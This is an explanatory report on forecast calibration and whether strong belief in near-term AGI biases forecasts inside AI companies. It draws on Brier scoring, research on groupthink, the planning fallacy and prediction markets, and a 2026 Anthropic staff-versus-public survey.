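# How strong belief in near-term AGI affects calibration inside AI organizations

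## What calibration means and how an organization's forecasts can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary, even among the companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people at these companies believe that AGI is only years away. They have said so in essays, interviews and plans, often with dates, and enough of those dates have passed to ask whether this belief makes their forecasts better or worse. Staff see results months before outsiders do, which could make their forecasts more accurate. But they also chose to work at these companies, and many hold shares whose value depends on how soon AGI arrives, which could bias them.

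The companies act on these expectations. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rests partly on the belief that powerful AI by 2030 is plausible. The plan therefore favors measures that the company could put in place quickly at any moment over methods that offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

Spending depends even more directly on forecast dates. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explained why. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Data centers take a year or two to reserve and build. If Amodei assumed two more years of tenfold growth, he would order enough computing for a company earning $1 trillion a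 year by the end of 2027. If growth then turned out to be fivefold, or came a year late, Anthropic would go bankrupt. So he buys less and, as Fortune (2026) reported, accepts the risk of running short of computing. The same expectations shape what the companies tell governments about how soon to act.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

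Forecasters can also be poorly calibrated even when they distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters put the chance below 20%, but only half the time when they put it at 80% or more. They could tell wet periods from dry ones but overstated how well. A reader who knew their record could have corrected for this by treating "90%" as an even chance.

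Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed in the same paper the score that now carries his name. In its modern form, for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own formula added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are double today's.)

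If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and five happen, each event that happens adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total and each that does not adds 0.7² = 0.49. The average is 0.29. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time, which requires no knowledge of the events, would have scored 0.25. If seven of the ten had happened, the 70% forecasts would have scored 0.21, which is better than 0.25.

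A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging it. Brier wrote that anyone who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*. The expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

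Researchers usually split a single score into its components. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) uses a standard division, in which the Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes, minus discrimination, plus calibration error. The variance depends only on the questions. In the ten-forecast example, it is 0.25 because half the events happened. Discrimination is zero because the forecaster gave the same number every time, and calibration error is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. The Brier score is therefore 0.25 − 0 + 0.04 = 0.29, as before.

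Mandel and Barnes applied the method to a working organization. They took 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from about six years of a strategic intelligence unit's reports and had subject experts establish what happened. The Brier score was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074, and the analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were more cautious than their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones justified. So an organization can forecast well, and its errors need not come from overconfidence.

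### Ranges that are too narrow

Many forecasts about AI concern when something will happen or how large it will be, and these are naturally expressed as ranges. The test of such forecasts is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a forecaster gives many ranges, each with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should contain the true value.

Corporate executives do badly on this test. Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market, mostly from chief financial officers, for *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). The return over the following year fell inside the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. Their ranges were on average 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2 points. Even in the calmest quarters, returns fell inside the ranges only 59% of the time. The executives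 whose ranges were too narrow for the market also gave ranges too narrow for their own firms' projects.

Ben-David and colleagues distinguish setting too narrow a range from optimism, which means getting the middle of the range wrong. The distinction is useful for AGI dates. Someone who predicts "2027, give or take a year" may be wrong about 2027, but the one-year margin may be the bolder claim.

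### What revisions reveal

Most AGI forecasts cannot be scored yet because their dates have not passed, but we can still examine how a forecaster's probabilities change. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. Someone who expects, on balance, to be more confident next year already has a reason to be more confident now.

Forecasters should not expect their probabilities to rise or fall on average, but they can sometimes predict the likely direction of a revision. People often state the rule too strongly and rule this out, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). A voter who is 99% sure which candidate won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become 100% sure. The 1% chance of falling to zero balances the 99% chance of that small rise. The rule also implies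 that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Carlsmith applied this to his own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, which he put at 5% in 2021 and more than doubled soon afterwards. He was not sure that the evidence in between justified the change, and allowed that he may have been wrong the first time.

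The same reasoning applies to dates. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in any given year expects to wait ten years. If a year passes without AGI, the expected date slips by one year. If AGI arrives that year, the date moves nine years closer. The first outcome has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, so the expected change is zero (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). The forecaster can therefore say "ten years from now" every year and still be consistent. By the forecaster's own numbers, there is a 35% chance that the date will slip every year for a decade.

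A bolder forecaster's predictions look miscalibrated after far fewer empty periods. If someone keeps forecasting a 50% chance of AGI within two years, and four such periods pass without it, they have seen something that would happen one time in sixteen if their forecasts were calibrated. A receding date therefore counts against a forecaster in proportion to the probability they had placed on the period that just passed.

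Forecast dates that keep moving earlier raise the opposite doubt. Carlsmith describes people who grow more worried each time an impressive new model appears, although they had expected models to improve about that fast. If they expected the improvement, their forecasts should already have accounted for it. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that the forecaster takes in only part of the evidence each time. But they can also come from one real surprise about the pace of progress that takes years to unfold, and a short series of revisions is rarely enough to tell the two apart.

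The test is weaker still when forecasters give only a date. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that for a yes-or-no question, the squared changes in a rational person's probability must add up, on average, to the uncertainty the person loses, measured as p(1 − p). When Augenblick and Rabin applied this result to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% too much movement. But they also prove that no such limit exists when a person reports only an expected value, because any sequence of expected values could be reasonable if the range of possible outcomes were wide enough. Moving a forecast from 2027 to 2028 and then to 2030 looks bad if the forecaster was nearly certain of 2027, but not if their range always ran to 2050.

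### Forecasts, bare dates, targets and promotion

In his interview with Patel, Amodei put a 90% chance on the arrival within ten years of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning vast numbers of AI copies with abilities like those of Nobel winners. He gave about even odds that it would arrive within one to three years. Because these forecasts have probabilities and time limits, anyone can score them once the periods end, provided people agree on what would count as arrival.

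In the same conversation he repeated his earlier date for such systems, 2026 or perhaps 2027, and called it a hunch that could be off by a year or two. A bare date like this is hard to grade because it is ambiguous. It might be the year by which the speaker thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or the single most likely year. These can be far apart. For example, a person could consider 2027 the most likely year, give it only a 20% chance, and think the chance of AGI arriving doesn't reach 50% until 2031.

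A target is different from a forecast. The OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible, and goals as what one would like to have happen. OpenAI's aim of building an automated "research intern" is a goal. A company that misses a target it privately thought 40% likely has not made a forecasting error. If it reaches the target, the reason may be hard work or a generous interpretation of success. Problems arise when staff or investors repeat a target as though it were a prediction.

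Some remarks are mainly promotional. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in Futurism), but the sentence gives no date or probability. In January 2025, after rumors that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he told followers that it had not and that they should lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025). He also told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Techmeme's summary, *A profile of Sam Altman*. Remarks like these cannot be given a Brier score, but they are evidence of how a company wants to appear.

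### Why the record is hard to grade

A single forecast is little evidence about calibration, whether or not it comes true. Suppose a company gives an event a 90% chance and it fails to happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss one such forecast in ten. If an outsider had given the same event 30%, the failure was seven times as probable under the outsider's forecast (0.7 against 0.1), which is fair evidence that the outsider understood that question better. But the miss is almost no evidence about how the company's other 90% forecasts will turn out. Even ten forecasts at 70% are too few, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time. The chance of seeing fifty or fewer come true out of a hundred would be below one in ten thousand, as long as the questions were independent. Forecasts of AGI are not independent, because a thousand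 employees who all expect it by 2027 will be right or wrong together, so their forecasts should be scored as roughly one.

Vague wording shrinks the sample further. In the intelligence unit that Mandel and Barnes studied, about 16% of forecasts had no numerical probability, and about 20% of those with numbers had an ambiguous outcome. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they could code only 2,013 of a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, which they did by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts made forecasts as part of their job, whereas AI executives mostly do so in passing.

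Forecasts of AGI are hard to score partly because the term has no settled definition. One of OpenAI's definitions is a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while Altman has spoken of a "magic intelligence in the sky", as Futurism noted. In a podcast quoted by Windows Central, he later said of AGI that "we never defined that", and proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by". If people can't tell whether an event has already happened, they can't score forecasts of its date. Narrower measures are easier to check. One is a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. A forecast that the time horizon will reach a certain level by a certain month can be clearly wrong, although the result still depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose.

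Outsiders see an organization's internal forecasts only when someone publishes or leaks them, and startling forecasts are more likely to get out than dull ones. Google's internal prediction markets offered a better view. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) studied these markets, in which employees traded on future outcomes, so that prices could serve as probabilities. It found an optimistic bias, which was stronger on days when Google's shares were rising, and newly hired employees were on the optimistic side. According to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), a later study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed firm found that prices were well calibrated overall, though Google's still leaned optimistic.

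The hardest obstacle to isolating the effect of belief in AGI is the lack of a comparison, since no leading AI company is staffed by people who doubt that AGI is near. Insiders may forecast well because they have access to unreleased work, or too boldly because of the ordinary optimism of people at growing firms. Google's staff showed that optimism before OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind existed. An overly hopeful forecast is therefore not enough to show that belief in AGI caused the error.

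Given these limits, judging a forecast requires knowing what the person said, how precisely they said it, who graded it, what happened, and what outsiders were saying at the time. The grader matters because forecasters often mark their own work. Amodei told Patel that his prediction about AI writing 90% of code had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that people had repeatedly misunderstood what he was predicting. Outsiders' views matter because a score means little without a baseline. In Brier's ten-forecast example, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, while giving the overall frequency of rain each time would have scored 0.42. AGI has no such frequency, so the nearest substitute is what informed people outside the companies expected when the forecast was made.

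## What research on committed groups says about their judgement

There is no AI company staffed by AGI doubters to compare against, so expectations about how belief in AGI affects forecasts have to come from research on presidents' advisers, students, political experts, a UFO cult and the staff of ordinary firms. Much of this research suggests that a committed group will be too confident, especially about its own projects. But some of the most famous studies are also the weakest, and groups forecast better than individuals under the right conditions.

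### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the poor decisions a close group makes when its members value agreement over testing their views. He developed the theory in the early 1970s from accounts of American policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared these failures with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. The symptoms he listed include a feeling of invulnerability, self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group. He thought the most important cause was cohesion, the members' attachment to each other and to the group.

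Cohesion turned out to be the weakest part of Janis's theory. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the case studies and 11 laboratory studies. Experimenters made some groups cohesive, for example by putting friends together or telling strangers that their personalities matched, and then gave each group a problem to solve. In several studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Esser also cites a meta-analysis of nine experiments that found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Its data hinted that cohesion led to worse decisions in large groups whose members liked each other, but not in groups united by commitment to the task.

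Leadership had a clearer effect. In four experiments, groups whose leaders pushed their own view, or had a strong need for power, considered fewer options or shared fewer facts. In one of these, by Leana in 1985, groups decided the order in which a firm should lay off six employees. When a directive leader stated a preferred solution early, the group tended to accept it, but its members privately agreed with their group's decision less than members of other groups did with theirs.

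Historical cases suggest the same. In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues rated ten government decisions and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted pressure to agree, while cohesion hardly did. But people who write about a famous failure know how it ended and look for what went wrong. Esser thought it too early to say whether groupthink theory was valid. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had still tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables adequately. The experiments also measured the quality of decisions and discussions, not the calibration of probabilities.

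A shared mission is therefore a weak warning sign in itself, and how a company arrives at its forecasts matters more. If a chief executive announces a date for AGI before employees give theirs, Leana's result suggests that employees will agree more in public than in private, so their anonymous answers should be more reliable than what they say in meetings or on stage.

NASA, a mission-driven organization, produced risk estimates that can be compared with its later record. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers were nearly right, while the managers were wrong by a factor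 of more than a thousand, though both groups had devoted their careers to spaceflight. This is a reason to look at the forecasts of technical staff at AI companies separately from those of executives.

### Group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave management students a set of dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new firm that might fail. The students stated the lowest odds of success at which they would advise taking the risk. After discussing the dilemmas in groups, they accepted lower odds than their average beforehand. Later experimenters found that on topics where people start out cautious, discussion makes them more cautious. In general, discussion moves like-minded people further in the direction they already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization.

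Political views shift in the same way. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. Members recorded their opinions privately before and after. Discussion made the liberal groups more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and narrowed the differences of opinion within each group.

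Psychologists have two main explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme after discussion. Members hear new arguments mostly for the side they already favor, and they like to be seen as holding the group's values at least as strongly as everyone else does.

A group can be right to end up more confident than its average member. Suppose five researchers each start at 50%, and each then runs a separate experiment that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the experiments are independent, the researchers should multiply their odds when they meet. That gives (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so together they should be nearly 99% sure. If all five had read about the same experiment instead, they should still be at 70% after the meeting, and they would be overconfident if they counted that experiment five times.

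Colleagues at an AI company who have all tried the same unreleased model are closer to the group that read about one experiment. If they were polarizing, their estimates would converge and move toward earlier dates even in months when the company had learned little. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to unpublished results. The classic polarization experiments mostly measured attitudes and tastes for risk, which have no correct answer, so they show that discussion shifts people's views, but not that it makes them less accurate.

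### Plans, and the view from outside

The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting one's own project to go faster than similar projects have gone. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honors theses. The students predicted an average of 34 days but took an average of 55, and about 30% finished by their predicted date. Their average estimate if everything went as badly as it possibly could was 49 days.

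Students who gave probabilities did no better. In 1995 the same three psychologists reported asking students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

To look for the cause of this optimism, Buehler and colleagues also had students think aloud while predicting their completion times. The students talked mostly about their plans and rarely about how long earlier work had taken. If they did remember a missed deadline, they tended to blame something that would not happen again. People who predicted someone else's completion time were not optimistic in this way, so the optimism seems to come from being the one with the plan.

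In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways to forecast a project. Forecasters who take the inside view work from the project's details, its plan and the obstacles they can foresee, while those who take the outside view look at how similar projects have turned out. Their best example came from Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Every member estimated that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, tried to recall other teams at the same stage, and said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. He had already known this when he gave an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. The team finished after eight years.

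A forecaster takes the outside view by collecting similar past projects, working out the distribution of their results, and deciding where the new project belongs in it, according to the Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy*. An AI company can do this for a data center or a product launch. For AGI, the answer depends on what counts as similar. Many past predictions of human-level AI failed, which suggests a long wait, but the recent growth in what models can do suggests a short one, so believers and doubters can both say they are taking the outside view.

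The planning fallacy thus supports firm predictions only about work a company must deliver itself. A company's deadlines for its own systems should slip more than its forecasts about the rest of the field. The fallacy is a weaker guide to how fast a whole technology will advance, because the work of many competitors adds up and no single plan has to succeed.

Founders of new firms are even more optimistic than students. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% gave their business at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and 33% gave it 10 in 10. They rated the prospects of similar businesses lower. Some of their certainty may have expressed determination, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy. Gavin Cassar followed Americans who were starting businesses, and reported in 2010 that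 they overestimated both their chances of getting started and their later sales. Those who had drawn up financial projections were more overoptimistic than those who had not, as one would expect if detailed plans strengthen the inside view. A detailed revenue model is therefore not evidence that an AI company's forecast is realistic.

### Experts with one big idea

Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 political and economic experts between the 1980s and 2003, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He typically asked them whether something, such as a country's growth or a government's hold on power, would increase, decrease or stay the same. The experts did little better than educated people forecasting outside their own field, and worse than simple statistical rules.

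Good forecasters differed from bad ones most in how they thought. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", terms he borrowed from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain the world through one big idea and apply it confidently to new cases, while foxes draw on many ideas and often qualify what they say. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme views making long-range predictions in their own specialty. Knowing more seemed to give them more ways to support what they already believed.

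Tetlock also recorded what experts said after their forecasts failed. Some said that the event had nearly happened. Others said that they were wrong only about the timing. Anyone who predicts AGI can easily use this second defense, because no number of years without AGI can show that it will never arrive. The forecaster may even be right that it will arrive, but the defense doesn't account for the probability they gave to the dates that have passed.

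The belief that AGI will soon arrive and transform everything could easily be the big idea of a hedgehog, Tetlock's term for someone who explains most things with one theory. But a person can hold that belief on good evidence, so holding it doesn't show poor judgement. A better test is whether they base all their other forecasts on it. If employees of an AI company are very sure of their forecasts about jobs, regulation, revenue and war, and derive them all from the same assumption about AGI, Tetlock's results suggest giving those forecasts less weight, even when the assumption is plausible.

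Average scores can also favor forecasters who gave a rare, large change little chance of happening. If a change happens in the last of ten years, a skeptic who gave it 5% each year has an average Brier score of 0.0925, and a believer who gave it 20% each year has 0.100. Lower scores are better, so the skeptic does slightly better, although the believer gave the change four times the probability in the year it happened. Tetlock considered the argument that hedgehogs deserve extra credit for foreseeing big events. When he adjusted the scores in their favor, their disadvantage shrank but did not disappear, because they had also predicted many upheavals that never came.

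### When a prophecy fails

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, predicted that a great flood would strike on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group, pretending to be believers, and paid several observers to do the same. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that committed members kept their faith after the saucers failed to arrive, and began eagerly seeking converts, which they had avoided before. The book became the best-known illustration of Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when a belief conflicts with the facts or with their own behavior, and may relieve it by holding the belief more tightly.

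The researchers' own notes contradict this account. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that Martin's group had been seeking converts for months before the predicted date. Members had published letters in a magazine, planned a book and tried to recruit teenagers. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. On December 18, she spent an hour and a half with a visiting sergeant. *When Prophecy Fails* presents the first conversation as part of a period of little recruiting and the second as evidence of new enthusiasm.

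Riecken also influenced what he was supposed to observe. The group revered him as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he criticized Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the case's famous message, that the group's goodness had saved the world from the flood, only after he returned and announced that his doubts were gone. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and her closest ally, Charles Laughead, said that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted".

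Not everyone thinks that Kelly's findings refute the original idea. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general despite the prophecy's failure. Kelly replies that only continued belief in the specific prophecy would support the original idea, since the failure did not refute a general belief in UFOs. Both accounts can be true, because the leaders gave up the prediction but kept the worldview it came from.

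Other groups did not follow Festinger's pattern either. According to Kelly, researchers who studied a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses after failed predictions found no burst of recruiting, and the Witnesses' recruiting declined. In a second paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly concludes that a failed prophecy most often ends the group. Earlier scholars thought most groups survive, partly because surviving groups are easier to find and study.

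The broader theory of dissonance is better supported than its most famous case. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), which the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote, cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians read an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article later expressed stronger faith in his divinity. A larger test had mixed results. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that 39 laboratories studied nearly 4,900 people, most of whom were asked to write in support of an unwelcome policy, usually higher tuition fees. Students who did so came to like the policy more, as the theory predicts. But the attitudes of those who had chosen to write changed no more than the attitudes of those who had been told to, which the theory does not predict.

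Failed prophecy can strengthen belief in some people, but there is no good evidence that it usually does so in groups. At an AI company, a missed date is more likely to lead to a later date, or to a new account of what the prediction meant, than to stronger belief. The general belief in AGI will probably survive, and that may be reasonable, since an AI company, unlike Martin, can point to models that improved as the date approached.

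Research on failed prophecy is by definition about groups that were wrong. Janis's work on groupthink began mostly with fiascos, and studies of student theses and new shops cover ordinary undertakings with long track records. Almost none of this research follows a group that expected a radical change, might have been right, and gave its probabilities before anyone knew the outcome. It therefore describes how mistaken groups behave but gives little idea of how often groups like the AI companies are mistaken. A company that was right about AGI might also have forceful leaders, excited employees and little patience with doubters. Those traits are evidence of error only to the extent that they are more common in groups that turn out to be wrong.

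### Teams and markets that forecast well

The best evidence in favor of groups comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues entered it with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, so any difference in accuracy was probably due to teamwork. Teams were more accurate than individuals, by 23% in the first year according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

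The organizers then put the best 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in teams together. They became about 50% more accurate, although one might have expected them to fall back toward the average, since some of their earlier success was surely luck.

These teams differed from a company in ways that probably helped. Their members were mostly strangers, with no careers or shares that depended on the answers. The organizers warned them about groupthink and taught them how to question each other's reasoning. Each person entered their own probability, and everyone received Brier scores. The questions usually closed within months, so people soon learned whether they had been right. An AI company could copy much of this by asking its staff for separate forecasts and scoring them. The tournament is weaker evidence about forecasts of AGI, because few of its questions concerned anything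 so distant or hard to define.

Research on prediction markets comes closer to conditions inside a company. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels and basic materials. Employees traded on questions such as how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter.

The markets did better than the companies' experts. At Ford, professional forecasters predict weekly sales of each model so the company can plan production. The market's average squared error was 25% lower than theirs, although the data covered only 13 weeks and the difference could have been luck (p = 0.104). At Google and Koch, the markets beat the estimates of the experts who had set up the questions. At Google, these experts often managed the products in question.

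Google's well-known optimism came from markets on whether projects would finish on time. Markets on product quality and the number of users showed no clear bias, and employees were slightly pessimistic in markets on events outside the company. Koch's markets dealt only with outside events, such as commodity prices and elections, and were almost unbiased. This fits the planning fallacy well, since employees were too optimistic about what they had to deliver but fairly realistic about outside events.

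Deadlines at Google were also targets. The company advised staff to set goals they would reach about 65% of the time, so a prediction market on a goal turned the target into a forecast. One senior executive told a company meeting that Google had failed to fill an important post for six quarters in a row, and that employees had bet heavily against it succeeding. He joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Google made the hire the next quarter.

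In Google's internal prediction markets, members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to be optimistic. Software engineers who had been at headquarters for longer were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. They knew the company well but had less at stake in any one project, and their trades moved prices back toward accuracy. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that new employees were optimistic because most had come straight from university and had not yet learned that Google's deadlines were goals rather than forecasts. On a day when Google's shares rose 2%, the prices of optimistic outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, but the effect faded within days.

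The optimism in Google's markets nearly disappeared between 2005 and 2007. Experienced traders bet against it and profited, while people who had lost money tended to stop trading. Google settled its markets every quarter, so a trader could learn from a dozen or more results within a year.

An AI company's staff can get similar practice by forecasting benchmark results and release dates, and their calibration on those questions should improve with experience, but a forecast that AGI will arrive within five years gives them no such practice. Fast growth also makes learning harder, because when a company doubles its staff in a year, half of them weren't there to see its earlier deadlines pass.

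## Why AI company staff expect faster progress than outsiders

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions about the future of AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve.

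AI company staff may expect faster progress because they have information outsiders lack. People who think AGI is near may also be more likely to join an AI company, and doubters more likely to leave. Staff may also gain money or status by predicting early dates. If staff know more, their forecasts deserve extra weight. If the company attracts believers, its average forecast will be too early even when every employee reasons well. Working at the company makes people worse forecasters only if these rewards distort their judgement.

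### What Anthropic asked

Anthropic polled staff in every department from August 9 to 12, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the survey. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned the public from August 11 to 23 through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

Respondents estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They were asked to judge what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way. Other questions covered how quickly AI would spread, how much it would do on its own, how much time it would save, and how easily people who lost their jobs would find new ones.

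| Measure | Anthropic staff | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | over half | 5% (those with jobs) |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |
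| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

Sacher and colleagues calculated the economic growth implied by each person's survey answers; nobody in the survey forecast growth directly. They used the answers of the 1,093 employees and 3,259 members of the public who had answered enough questions, and an economic model that Anthropic had built for a set of scenarios it published in September. In the scenario without AI, the US economy grows by about 2% a year, judging by the figures in Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*. Even the typical American's answers imply growth more than twice as fast. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in less than four and a half years. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between the groups.

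*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so the response rate was probably about a quarter, or somewhat higher if the company was smaller in August. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, but that can't explain most of the gap on Nobel-level discoveries. Even if only 60% of nonrespondents shared the majority's view, the company-wide figure would be about 68%.

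Excluding undecided people from the analysis probably makes the gap look smaller. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of public respondents answered "don't know". Counting them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The figures on people's own work are harder to compare, because Anthropic's employees mostly work at computers and many Americans don't. A nurse who thinks AI could do 20% of their job and a programmer who thinks it could do 80% of theirs may expect AI to have the same abilities.

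The 91% is also a share of staff, not a probability. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 60% likely, nearly all of them might give a date before 2030. The survey therefore shows which way staff lean but not how sure they are, so nobody will be able to compute a Brier score from it. People may also dispute the outcome. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to the makers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the AI or its makers made that discovery.

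### How outside experts compare

Many members of the public know little about AI, so informed outsiders are a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, but also some industry leaders, so not all of its members are outsiders.

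The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

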